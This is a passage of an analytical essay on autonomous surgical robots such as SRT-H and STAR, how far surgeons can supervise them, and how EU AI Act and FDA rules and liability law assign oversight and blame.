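Robots at levels 2 and 3 limit the danger by having the surgeon review the plan and decide which automated actions to run. This suits bone because a CT scan shows its shape in advance, it keeps that shape until the robot cuts it, and the robot can usually pause without harming the patient. Soft tissue, however, stretches and shifts as the surgeon works, so a plan can go out of date within seconds.

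Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features described in their FDA documents, and these features helped with tasks such as moving the camera and aligning the patient with a scan. The autonomy of robots on sale by 2023 therefore came mostly from programmed sequences. Robots that learn to operate by copying people are newer and more experimental.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

The best-known example is SRT-H, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. Kim, Chen and colleagues, mainly from Johns Hopkins University and Stanford University, describe it as a step towards autonomous surgery in clinics. Its robot performs part of a gallbladder removal, an operation that US surgeons carry out about 700,000 times a year. Before removing the gallbladder, the surgeon has to close and cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery.

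SRT-H runs two neural networks on a research version of the da Vinci. Engineers call each network a policy, meaning a program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The project's web page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), explains how they divide the work:

1. The high-level policy looks at the camera images and produces an instruction in words for the current task, such as placing the next clip.
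2. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that marks whether a correction is necessary.
3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If the flag is on, it receives the correction instead.
4. The low-level policy turns that instruction into movements of the instruments, and the cycle repeats.

If the gripper closes beside the gallbladder and misses it, the high-level policy turns the flag on and sends a correction. The low-level policy then moves the gripper, and the robot goes back to the original task. Because the corrections are in words, a surgeon supervising the robot can give it the same kind of instruction. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, SRT-H responds to spoken corrections like "move the left arm a bit to the left".

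*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Some begin with an instrument in a bad position and show how to recover. Cosmos says that the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons, but according to the paper, two non-clinical research assistants gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. The robot therefore learned mainly how to make the movements and had little opportunity to learn how an experienced surgeon decides whether to make them.

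The team divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on the duct and cuts it, returning to its starting position after each action, for a total of eight tasks. It repeats these eight tasks on the artery.

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders not seen in training, and it completed the sequence on all eight. The robot corrected itself about six times per run, according to the news site ZME Science, and surgeons were faster but moved less smoothly. A person still reloaded the clips and changed the instruments.

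Axel Krieger, who led the work, called it "really a full procedure". The paper's claim of "step-level autonomy" is more accurate, because clipping and cutting the two tubes is only one phase of the operation. ZME Science puts the robot at level 4, which also seems too high if that level requires a complete procedure.

### What eight successes can show

According to the project's page, a long procedure is harder to automate because every task in it has to succeed. We can use this to estimate how much we can learn from eight perfect runs. Suppose each task succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A run of 17 tasks then succeeds with probability *p*¹⁷, and all eight runs succeed with probability *p*¹³⁶.

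| Success rate per task | Success rate per run | Chance of eight perfect runs |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 84% | 25% |
| 98% | 71% | 6% |

A robot that failed in about one operation in six would have a one-in-four chance of succeeding in all eight operations, as SRT-H did. The eight successes are impressive evidence that a robot can link many delicate tasks together, but they provide little evidence about whether SRT-H is reliable enough for patients.

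Without self-corrections, a robot that slipped six times per run might rarely finish. The project's page shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once before the high-level policy redirects it to one. Recovering from such a slip is a strength, but the same movement that misses a dead gallbladder harmlessly might tear a vessel in a patient.

### What the experiment left out

The organs came from dead pigs, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye in place of blood, which suggests that a change of colour doesn't confuse the software. But the dye test didn't reproduce bleeding from a cut artery, which hides the cut and becomes more dangerous the longer the surgeon takes to find it.

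People also did much of the difficult work beforehand. For the training data, they first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. This stage requires surgical judgement because mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cutting it is one of the worst errors in gallbladder surgery. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. They clamped the end of the duct to stop bile from leaking and used a third robotic arm to hold the organ still. If the team prepared the eight test organs in the same way, SRT-H has not yet faced many of the situations in which a surgeon would slow down or ask for help.

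A hospital can't exclude patients for having arteries in unusual places. The 10% figure comes from pigs and may differ in people, but a robot for general use would need to either handle such anatomy or recognise it and stop. The hardware would also have to change, because the cameras on the robot's wrists are too bulky for the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

### Work on living tissue

SRT-H's forerunner, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), had already operated on living animals. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that STAR stitched soft tissue under supervision more consistently than human surgeons. It later joined sections of pig bowel through keyhole incisions. However, Cosmos reports that STAR needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a rigid plan. STAR is therefore better evidence that a robot can cope with living tissue, while SRT-H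 is better evidence that one can adapt to an organ it has not seen before. Together, the two results do not show that a single robot can do both.

More recent experiments leave the same gap. Lu and colleagues used data from 21 real operations to train software that directs a robot as it makes the six bone cuts for a knee replacement. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, the average success rate was 86%. This is promising for a research system, but at that rate in patients, a surgeon would have to rescue too many operations.

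*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports trials in living subjects of a robot that controlled the camera view throughout complete soft-tissue operations. Compared with a human assistant, the robot gave a better view and was associated with a lower workload. Camera control is a sensible place to begin because a surgeon with a poor view can stop cutting until the camera moves, but these results are weak evidence about a robot that cuts tissue.

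Camera control also dominates the wider research. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon who keeps overall control. About 70% of the studies were on guiding the endoscope. Researchers did 62% of the evaluations on phantoms and split the rest evenly between computer simulations and tissue outside the body. The review set out to include those kinds of test, so the absence of live-animal tests from its figures doesn't prove that nobody has done them. But *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* notes a lack of studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients.

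### How far an instrument travels before someone stops it

A surgeon supervising such a robot has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and stop the machine. If these stages take *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and *t*₄ seconds and the instrument moves at speed *v*, it travels

*v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄)

before it comes to rest. Suppose the surgeon takes 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.4 to understand, 0.2 to decide and 0.3 to stop the robot, for a total of 1.5 seconds. An instrument moving at 3 mm per second would travel 4.5 mm in that time. The following examples use invented numbers:

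| Situation | Speed | Time to stop | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive surgeon | 3 mm per second | 1.5 seconds | 4.5 mm |
| Attentive surgeon, slower robot | 1 mm per second | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 mm |
| Remote surgeon with a half-second delay | 3 mm per second | 2 seconds | 6 mm |
| Surgeon looking at another screen | 3 mm per second | 4 seconds | 12 mm |

If an artery lies 3 mm beyond the point where the instrument first goes wrong, even the attentive surgeon cannot stop a robot moving at 3 mm per second in time. The robot would have to move at less than 2 mm per second. SRT-H is slower than a surgeon, which may therefore be an advantage while people still have to supervise it.

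Distance is a poor measure of some dangers. Scissors already around the wrong tube need to move only a few millimetres to cut it, and the surgeon may see no sign of trouble until they close. Requiring the surgeon's approval before such an action is more useful than relying on the surgeon to stop it. In the gallbladder sequence, the robot places six clips and makes two cuts. Pausing for five seconds before each one so that the surgeon could confirm the target would add only 40 seconds to the operation. The surgeon might begin to confirm without looking, as a radiologist might with ablation plans, but eight deliberate checks are probably easier to sustain than constant readiness to hit a stop button.

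Automatic limits can also act faster than a person. Lu and colleagues' software blocks any command to cut until the robot has aligned its tool with the planned surface. This prevents misaligned cuts, provided the bone's position has been registered correctly. If the registration is wrong, as it can be in sinus surgery, the software may allow a cut in the wrong place.

A robot could also signal when it needs the surgeon's help. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes how STAR shared control with the surgeon based on how certain its software was. The SRT-H team wants to add uncertainty estimates too. These should shorten the time it takes to notice problems that make the software uncertain, but surgeons would still have to catch its confident errors without help.

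Stopping the robot may not end the danger. The surgeon usually has time to think if the robot stops partway through milling a cavity in bone, but has to find and close the bleeding vessel straight away if it stops after cutting an artery. A supervisor therefore needs to be able to finish the operation by hand, which may be harder after years of watching a robot do it. The colonoscopy studies examined this problem.

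### When experienced supervisors step in

An experiment outside medicine gives some idea of how expertise affects takeover. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) to supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. In each of four scenarios the robot ran into difficulty, and the participant could intervene once by giving it a new point to head for.

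Novices intervened earlier than the more experienced groups, who waited until closer to the moment of failure because they knew that the robot sometimes freed itself. When experienced and intermediate participants stepped in, the robot explored significantly more of the tunnels than it did without intervention, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help.

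The novices were not aware of this. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, slightly above the experienced group's 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. Novices also had a particularly strong preference for a robot that asks for help. That would be risky if it led them to assume that a robot was doing well whenever it didn't ask.

These results fit the view that a supervisor needs to know the task, since intervening early did not make up for intervening poorly. But they are only exploratory. Five experienced people are too few to represent experts in general, only 19 of the 27 participants gave complete confidence ratings, and the analysis seems to treat the 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four.

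The experts' patience may also not carry over to surgery. Waiting to see whether a robot stuck in a tunnel recovers wastes only time, but a surgical robot may be cutting while the surgeon waits to see whether it corrects its aim. Experienced surgeons might know this and intervene sooner, or they might trust a familiar robot for a second too long. Researchers could find out by planting errors in a simulator, as with the anatomy labels in pituitary surgery.

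### The case for letting robots do more

Robots may execute some movements better than people. SRT-H took smoother and shorter paths than surgeons, and STAR's stitches were more consistent. In one simulation that Colan and colleagues describe, teams of people and AI completed every task, with fewer collisions when the person held the tissue and the AI controlled the cutting instrument. Smoother movement benefits a patient only if it leads to a better outcome, such as less damaged tissue or fewer leaks. The pigs in the gallbladder experiment were dead, so it couldn't measure recovery.

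Reducing staff's exposure to radiation is a good reason to use robots but a weaker reason to make them autonomous, because hospitals can get most of the benefit while doctors stay in control. CorPath GRX, one of the level 2 robots, lets a doctor steer catheters with a joystick from a separate workspace. The doctor is protected by distance from the X-rays, which doesn't require the robot's automated movements. In Hiraki and colleagues' needle trial, the physicians controlled the robot throughout and received no measurable radiation.

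Some surgical tasks need movements too fine or too fast for a hand, such as working on retinal structures that can be much thinner than a hair, or carrying out a laser's programmed sequence. Ceylan, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Milli/Microrobots with A Value-Centered Readiness Framework*, describe tiny untethered robots that might reach parts of the body that current instruments can't reach safely. For example, when twins share a placenta and blood flows unevenly between them, surgeons can seal blood vessels on the placenta, but their relatively large instruments may rupture the membranes. A soft robot under 2 mm wide might do less damage. Most such robots are still laboratory demonstrations.

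If only a machine can make the movement, the surgeon can't take over. They would have to supervise by choosing the target, watching the images, stopping the robot and getting it out. This is less control than a surgeon has over a da Vinci, but it may be reasonable if the alternative is a more dangerous operation or no operation at all.

The last argument is about places without surgeons. Hansen and colleagues cite a prediction that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, and the need is greater in remote areas and war zones. As with nerve blocks, a patient with no access to an expert might reasonably accept a worse operator. But SRT-H needs people to supply it with clips and instruments, and probably to expose the anatomy first. The patient also needs an anaesthetic and someone to deal with complications. Few places have all of this but no surgeon, so a robot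 that performs one phase of an operation does little to improve access to surgery.

Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, reports another possibility, in which one remote expert directs several robots that handle the simpler tasks themselves. This could let a scarce surgeon treat more patients, but several robots may need help at once. If an expert supervised five robots and each independently needed attention 10% of the time, two or more would need it simultaneously about 8% of the time. That might be acceptable when the robots can pause safely, but much less so when patients are bleeding.

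### The case for keeping a surgeon in charge

Rare complications are the most obvious reason to keep a surgeon. A robot that learns from demonstrations has the least practice with rare events, and the people who collect the data may leave out unusual cases, as Hansen and colleagues did. Simulators can create rare events for training, but someone has to think of them first. Surgeons also meet complications they have never seen. They can draw on general knowledge of the body, ask a colleague or choose a safer operation, though they will sometimes get it wrong.

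Surgeons sometimes need to change the aim of an operation. A surgeon who finds a badly inflamed gallbladder may remove only part of it, switch to open surgery, or place a drain and come back later. A robot that has learned to clip and cut two tubes cannot do any of these. Future software might offer these options, but choosing between them can depend on what risks the patient was willing to take.

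Surgeons, engineers, companies and US government agencies took a similar view at the workshop Wachs describes, held in Indianapolis in December 2025. They expected autonomy to come first in predictable, image-guided work such as joint replacement, needle biopsy and catheter procedures. They expected that, for the foreseeable future, people would still lead work that involves soft tissue, bleeding and changes of plan. In the near term they favoured shared control, in which the robot performs limited tasks under a surgeon's supervision.

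This is expert opinion, and the workshop was not designed to test it. The discussion groups had about 30 minutes for their questions, and the organisers wanted to build support for a new research centre. The division between rigid and soft tissue is still plausible because it matches the robots already on sale. *At the cutting edge*, an earlier analysis from King's College London (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025), attributes the interest in autonomous surgery to hopes of better precision, fewer errors and improved outcomes. It appeared a few months before SRT-H was published, and it is also opinion rather than a trial.

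Workshop participants complained that society forgives human error under stress but expects near-perfection from robots, so one visible failure might lead people to reject a robot that is safer than surgeons. Rejecting it for that reason alone would lead to avoidable deaths. There is still some reason to hold robots to a higher standard, because a software fault can affect every hospital that uses the robot, while a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. Hospitals may therefore want more evidence before trusting a robot than they would for another surgeon, but they shouldn't demand that it never fail.

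Defenders of human control also appeal to the surgeon's duty to the patient. A patient agrees to an operation after talking to someone who knows them, and expects that person to protect their interests while they are unconscious. A robot can't take on this relationship. But the surgeon can fulfil this duty without performing every movement, just as a surgeon can let an assistant close the wound. If good trials showed that a robot placed clips more safely, a surgeon who insisted on placing them by hand would put their own role ahead of the patient. The surgeon would still have to decide whether the patient needed the operation, whether the anatomy suited the robot and when to abandon the plan.

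## Law and liability: who must supervise and who answers for harm

A surgeon who lets a robot place clips still owes the patient a duty of care, and the hospital and the robot's maker also have duties. European and American law divide these duties differently. The European Union specifies what a person supervising a high-risk AI system must be able to do, while the United States relies more on what the FDA allows a maker to claim about each device.

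### What the maker must build in

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its strictest rules for high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, these include AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices. The product must also require assessment by an outside body, as most software that guides treatment does. An anatomy overlay sold as a medical device would normally qualify as high-risk.

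Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

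1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The power to override is the easiest to provide. The London surgeons had it because they could choose not to press the foot pedal and work from the plain picture. A safe stop is much harder to provide because a robot cannot stop safely partway through cutting an artery. Its maker might have to make it pause for the surgeon's approval before each cut.

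The duty on automation bias is weak because it requires only that supervisors be able to stay aware of the bias. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and general teaching about AI has not prevented such mistakes.

In sinus surgery, the most useful of the five abilities would be noticing faults. A surgeon can always ignore a navigation display but has no reason to if it looks normal. A maker could provide an automatic warning when the tracker slips, or a prompt to touch a landmark with each new instrument. Article 14 doesn't name such features, so whether makers must provide them depends largely on how strictly regulators and standards bodies interpret "effectively".

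The article also covers risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. A novice using an overlay to perform nerve blocks alone seems an obvious example, so a maker could not assume an expert will be present.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a share of errors that supervisors must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for medical devices. A second person's check would be impractical in the middle of an operation, but a hospital could arrange one for an ablation plan.

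### What the hospital must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and in these cases the deployer is usually the hospital. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

This wording doesn't require the supervisor to be a doctor, or even to be in the room. A radiographer who reviews bladder outlines every day might meet the standard, while a consultant who has never used the software might not. That seems sensible, but it leaves hospitals to decide what competence is necessary, and they have a financial reason to set a low standard.

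*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether they can catch an error. A specialist certificate is better evidence, but the colonoscopy studies suggest that the doctor may have since lost the skill it certifies. A recent test of whether the doctor catches planted errors would be more convincing than either.

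Hospitals must also follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must tell the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately.

Hospitals must keep any of the system's automatic logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A patient who spends a year recovering from a stroke before seeing a lawyer could find that the logs are already gone. After a serious complication, a hospital would be wise to save the logs with the medical record, since they may be the only evidence of what the surgeon saw on the screen.

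### When the European duties begin

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date the duties start to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned.

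Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules covered such systems only if their makers significantly changed the design after the rules began to apply. An overlay on sale before August 2028 that changes little afterwards could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that such a component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used only for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety no longer counts. This could exclude a feature that tidies the surgeon's screen layout, but it should not affect an overlay that is a medical device in its own right.

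Device makers had wanted a larger change. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body sought a single route to compliance, with the AI requirements applied through the existing Medical Devices Regulation. The amendment kept medical devices under the AI Act. But in December 2025 the European Commission had proposed a separate reform of device law that would exempt medical devices from most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. Under that proposal, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it later wrote rules for devices.

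The German Medical Association (2026) objects that device law has no concept of a deployer, so the hospital's duties could disappear. It wants human oversight written into the regulation, and no exemption until the new rules are in force. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) similarly argues that hospitals already use these systems and that later rules have no guaranteed date or scope.

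The industry reasonably complains that manufacturers must satisfy two overlapping sets of requirements, but this doesn't justify removing the hospital's duties, which device law does not duplicate. The European Parliament's public health committee seems to make the same distinction. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee supports removing redundant requirements but wants medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament must still vote on this position and negotiate with the member states.

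The Commission can also limit how the AI Act applies where a sector's own law has equivalent requirements. Orrick reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin for medical devices, to adopt an act clarifying how this will work. Makers may therefore have to prepare for rules that the Commission could still narrow.

### The American approach

In the United States, the FDA authorises a device for an intended use, which can specify who should use it and for what. Under ScanNav's authorisation, for example, the user or supervisor is expected to be an anaesthesiologist who can perform the blocks independently. This restricts how the company may market the software. The FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so a hospital that let a less qualified person use ScanNav alone would not necessarily break device law. If a patient were harmed, however, their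 lawyer could cite the label as evidence that the hospital had been careless.

Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, the software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out:

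1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other medical signals.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

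The law firm Frier Levitt notes that software must meet all four criteria. A program that colours nerves on an ultrasound image fails the first, so it does not qualify even if the anaesthetist is free to ignore it. A program that used only blood tests and medication lists to flag patients at risk of bleeding from a biopsy could qualify if it met the other three.

Images warrant different treatment because a doctor can't retrace how a neural network turned pixels into the outline of an artery. Advice about a blood thinner, by contrast, can be checked against the patient's test results and a published guideline. Doctors can check the outline by looking at the anatomy themselves, but this doesn't show them how the software produced it. That check is also less useful for structures that experts struggle to identify, such as the radial nerve.

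The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, to allow independent review, the software should explain its intended users, inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, and relate its output to the particular patient.

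According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA dropped most of the wording that automatically denied the exemption to software for time-critical decisions. It now considers urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the recommendation. Both factors would count against most software used during a procedure. An anaesthetist with a needle in the patient's neck has no time to read about a program's validation, so many overlays would probably fail the fourth criterion even if the first did not exist.

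In the United States, a clinician's review can help take software out of device regulation, while in the EU, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. Because the American test concerns what the maker intends the professional to be able to do, software could pass it even if busy doctors rarely reviewed its recommendations. That is another reason to be glad that the exemption does not extend to medical images.

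### How doctors word the principle

The German Medical Association holds that physicians are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment and must be able to oversee all of it, including recommendations from AI. In its view, nobody can delegate this task, "especially not to AI".

In their review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, Kocak and Cuocolo similarly call final supervision by a radiologist indispensable in all AI-supported work. The radiologist should have the authority to accept or override the output, and borderline cases should go to an expert. The review is not a professional society's statement, and it mostly concerns reading scans.

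| Source | Who should supervise | What the supervisor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A person with the necessary competence, training and authority | Understand, override and stop the system |
| FDA's authorisation of ScanNav | An anaesthesiologist, as user or supervisor | Perform the nerve blocks independently |
| German Medical Association | A physician | Oversee the whole of diagnosis and treatment |
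| *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* | A radiologist | Validate or override AI output |

If physicians can't delegate oversight at all, a radiographer could not approve the daily outlines in radiotherapy, even if tests showed that radiographers caught more errors than physicians. The AI Act would allow a radiographer to approve them. The German doctors could reply that their principle is met as long as a physician oversees the treatment as a whole. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the principle less strict than it sounds.

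Only the FDA's wording for ScanNav specifies skill in the particular procedure. Being a physician is a poor substitute for that skill, because a dermatologist is no better able than an engineer to spot a misplaced label beside the carotid artery.

Neither the German Medical Association's paper nor Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the supervisor to be in the room. A remote expert can check a nerve-block view before the needle goes in, but can't treat a seizure afterwards. A rule for procedures would be better if it specified which steps need someone at the bedside.

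### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

The details vary between countries, but there are usually three parties an injured patient might sue. The operator is liable for negligence, meaning care that falls below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and causes the injury. The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as poor training or maintenance. The maker may be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning.

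Suppose a navigation display is 4 mm out and the surgeon tears an artery. Liability would depend heavily on why nobody caught the error:

| What happened | Who is most likely to be liable |
|---|---|
| The surgeon skipped a landmark check that competent colleagues make | The surgeon, and often the hospital as employer |
| The hospital kept using software after a recall notice told it not to | The hospital |
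| The software misplaced the instrument, and reasonable checks could not have revealed it | The maker |
| The software was faulty, and the surgeon also ignored clear signs of it | The maker and the surgeon, in shares that a court would decide |

The facts are less clear in real cases than in these invented ones, because the patient was unconscious, the surgeon may remember little, and the maker may control the tools for reading the logs. The two Texas lawsuits over TruDi show how hard it can be even to establish whether the display was wrong.

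Warnings can also shift liability towards the doctor. In much of the United States, the maker of a device that only doctors can prescribe or use can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If a label warns anaesthetists not to rely too heavily on an overlay, the company can cite that warning after an accident, even though it doesn't help the anaesthetist tell which outline is wrong.

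Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, patients can hold manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume these points in some technically complex cases.

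A right to compensation is worth little if the maker can't pay. The German Medical Association cites the scandal over breast implants made by the French company PIP. French law required liability insurance, so injured people in France received compensation, but the insurance did not cover those elsewhere. EU device law now requires makers to have enough financial cover for such claims. The reform proposed in December 2025 would drop this requirement and the joint liability of foreign makers' EU representatives.

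The association argues that if the EU makes it easier to bring devices to market, it should strengthen liability instead of weakening it. This is persuasive, particularly for AI, where many makers are young companies. If a bankrupt maker has no insurance, the patient's lawyer has good reason to pursue the surgeon and the hospital, who are insured.

### Blame for errors the supervisor could not have caught

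The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*.

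The earlier model of navigation errors shows how unfair this could be. It assumed that a surgeon acts on 90% of the errors for which they have evidence independent of the display:

| | Open, well-lit sinus | Instrument out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with independent evidence | 90% | 20% |
| Errors the surgeon catches | 81% | 18% |
| Errors missed despite evidence | 9% | 2% |
| Errors missed with no evidence | 10% | 80% |
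| Share of missed errors that gave no warning | 53% | 98% |

With these invented numbers, blaming the surgeon for every missed error would be wrong about half the time in the open sinus and nearly always when the instrument was out of sight. Surgeons can sometimes obtain more evidence, for example by taking an X-ray before inflating a balloon, and one who fails to do this when competent colleagues would can fairly take some blame. But requiring a surgeon to "remain in control" does not provide evidence that is otherwise unavailable.

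In principle, negligence law already protects a surgeon who did everything a competent colleague would have done, but an error often looks more obvious after the injury than it did at the time. The surgeon is also easier to identify than a fault in the software, and may settle a claim to avoid years of litigation.

Fear of liability can make supervision worse. Surgeons who expect to be blamed whenever they follow an AI system may reject good advice. Manufacturers have less reason to improve a product if someone else is liable for its failures.

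Supporters of a supervision rule reply that a specific person must have the duty to stop the procedure. If a robot's instrument drifts towards an artery while the surgeon, the hospital's technician and the company's representative are all watching, each may assume that another will act. If the rule names one of them, that person can't leave it to the others, and the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation.

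I find this reply a convincing reason to name a supervisor, but it doesn't justify making that person liable for everything. A hospital can give one surgeon the duty to stop the robot, while courts hold that surgeon liable only for errors the surgeon had the time, evidence and authority to prevent. The maker would remain liable for its own faults. The German Medical Association takes a similar position, holding physicians responsible for treatment while also demanding stronger liability for makers.

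### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems look safe

Some critics think these rules do harm even when courts assign blame fairly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms, he says, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the system.

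Others have made similar criticisms of Article 14. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on human oversight to reduce risk when there is no evidence that such oversight works. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which concerns public services, found that the draft law put little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but it sets no standard for how well they must perform.

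Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show why it is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the decision.

Some evidence supports human oversight of AI in medicine, so the claim that there is none is too sweeping here. Radiologists working with AI in the MASAI trial found more cancers without missing more, and regulators assess medical devices before hospitals can buy them. Surgeons can also check the AI's output by feeling the bone or using a Doppler probe, whereas an official reviewing a computer's risk score may have little else to go on. Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met, so oversight is not meant to make up for a bad product.

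But most of the medical evidence concerns whether doctors do better with AI, not whether they catch its errors. Green's demand for evidence on the second question is the most useful part of his argument. Before adopting an overlay, a hospital could require a test of whether surgeons like its own catch planted errors under realistic time pressure. If they caught few, adding a supervisor's signature would not solve the problem, and the hospital would need better software, an independent check or a narrower use.

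This would take time, and patients might have to wait for a useful tool. It would be excessive for a program that only suggests which scan to read next, and hard to justify where the alternative is no treatment. For software that helps a surgeon decide where to cut, a few days in a simulator seems a modest requirement. Public approval of each purchase makes less sense for a hospital than for a government, since regulators and ethics committees already do some of that work.

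### What hospitals must give their supervisors

Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, looked at what happens between regulatory approval and everyday use. Between 2019 and 2021 he held 40 interviews with 35 people working on AI in English healthcare, including 17 regulators and standard-setters, seven technology developers and six clinicians. Several interviewees worried about what Macrae calls supervisory degradation, in which an organisation fails to support the people who supervise its automated systems.

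The interviewees considered training essential. One clinician thought it should be as basic as "how to read an x-ray; how to read an AI". Another participant distinguished learning to use a device from learning to supervise a system. An anaesthetist can learn to switch on an overlay in minutes, but needs longer to learn that it often puts colours in the wrong place above the groin and leaves structures uncoloured in the thigh.

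Training should also cover how to interpret high-confidence results and the absence of a warning. Macrae's interviewees warned that neural networks can be wrong even when their confidence is high, so sending only low-confidence cases to a human would miss some errors. One regulator pointed out that a program might recognise 100 abnormalities but not "normal". A doctor who doesn't know this may take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

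Supervisors also need to be able to challenge and override the output, or add information that the software lacks. An override button is of little use if a junior radiographer must find a consultant before rejecting an outline, while the patient's bladder fills on the couch. Article 26 lists authority separately from competence and training, and a hospital could meet the authority requirement by letting any trained supervisor pause treatment without asking permission or fearing punishment.

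Macrae's interviewees worried about systems that demand constant vigilance, such as those that make clinicians cross-check every area AI highlights on a chest X-ray. Some preferred to have AI check the human's work in the background. The COVER-ALL trial of ablation margins supports this preference, since its software detected shortfalls that radiologists had missed by eye. Hospitals that have staff monitor AI instead need to give them enough time and limit their other tasks.

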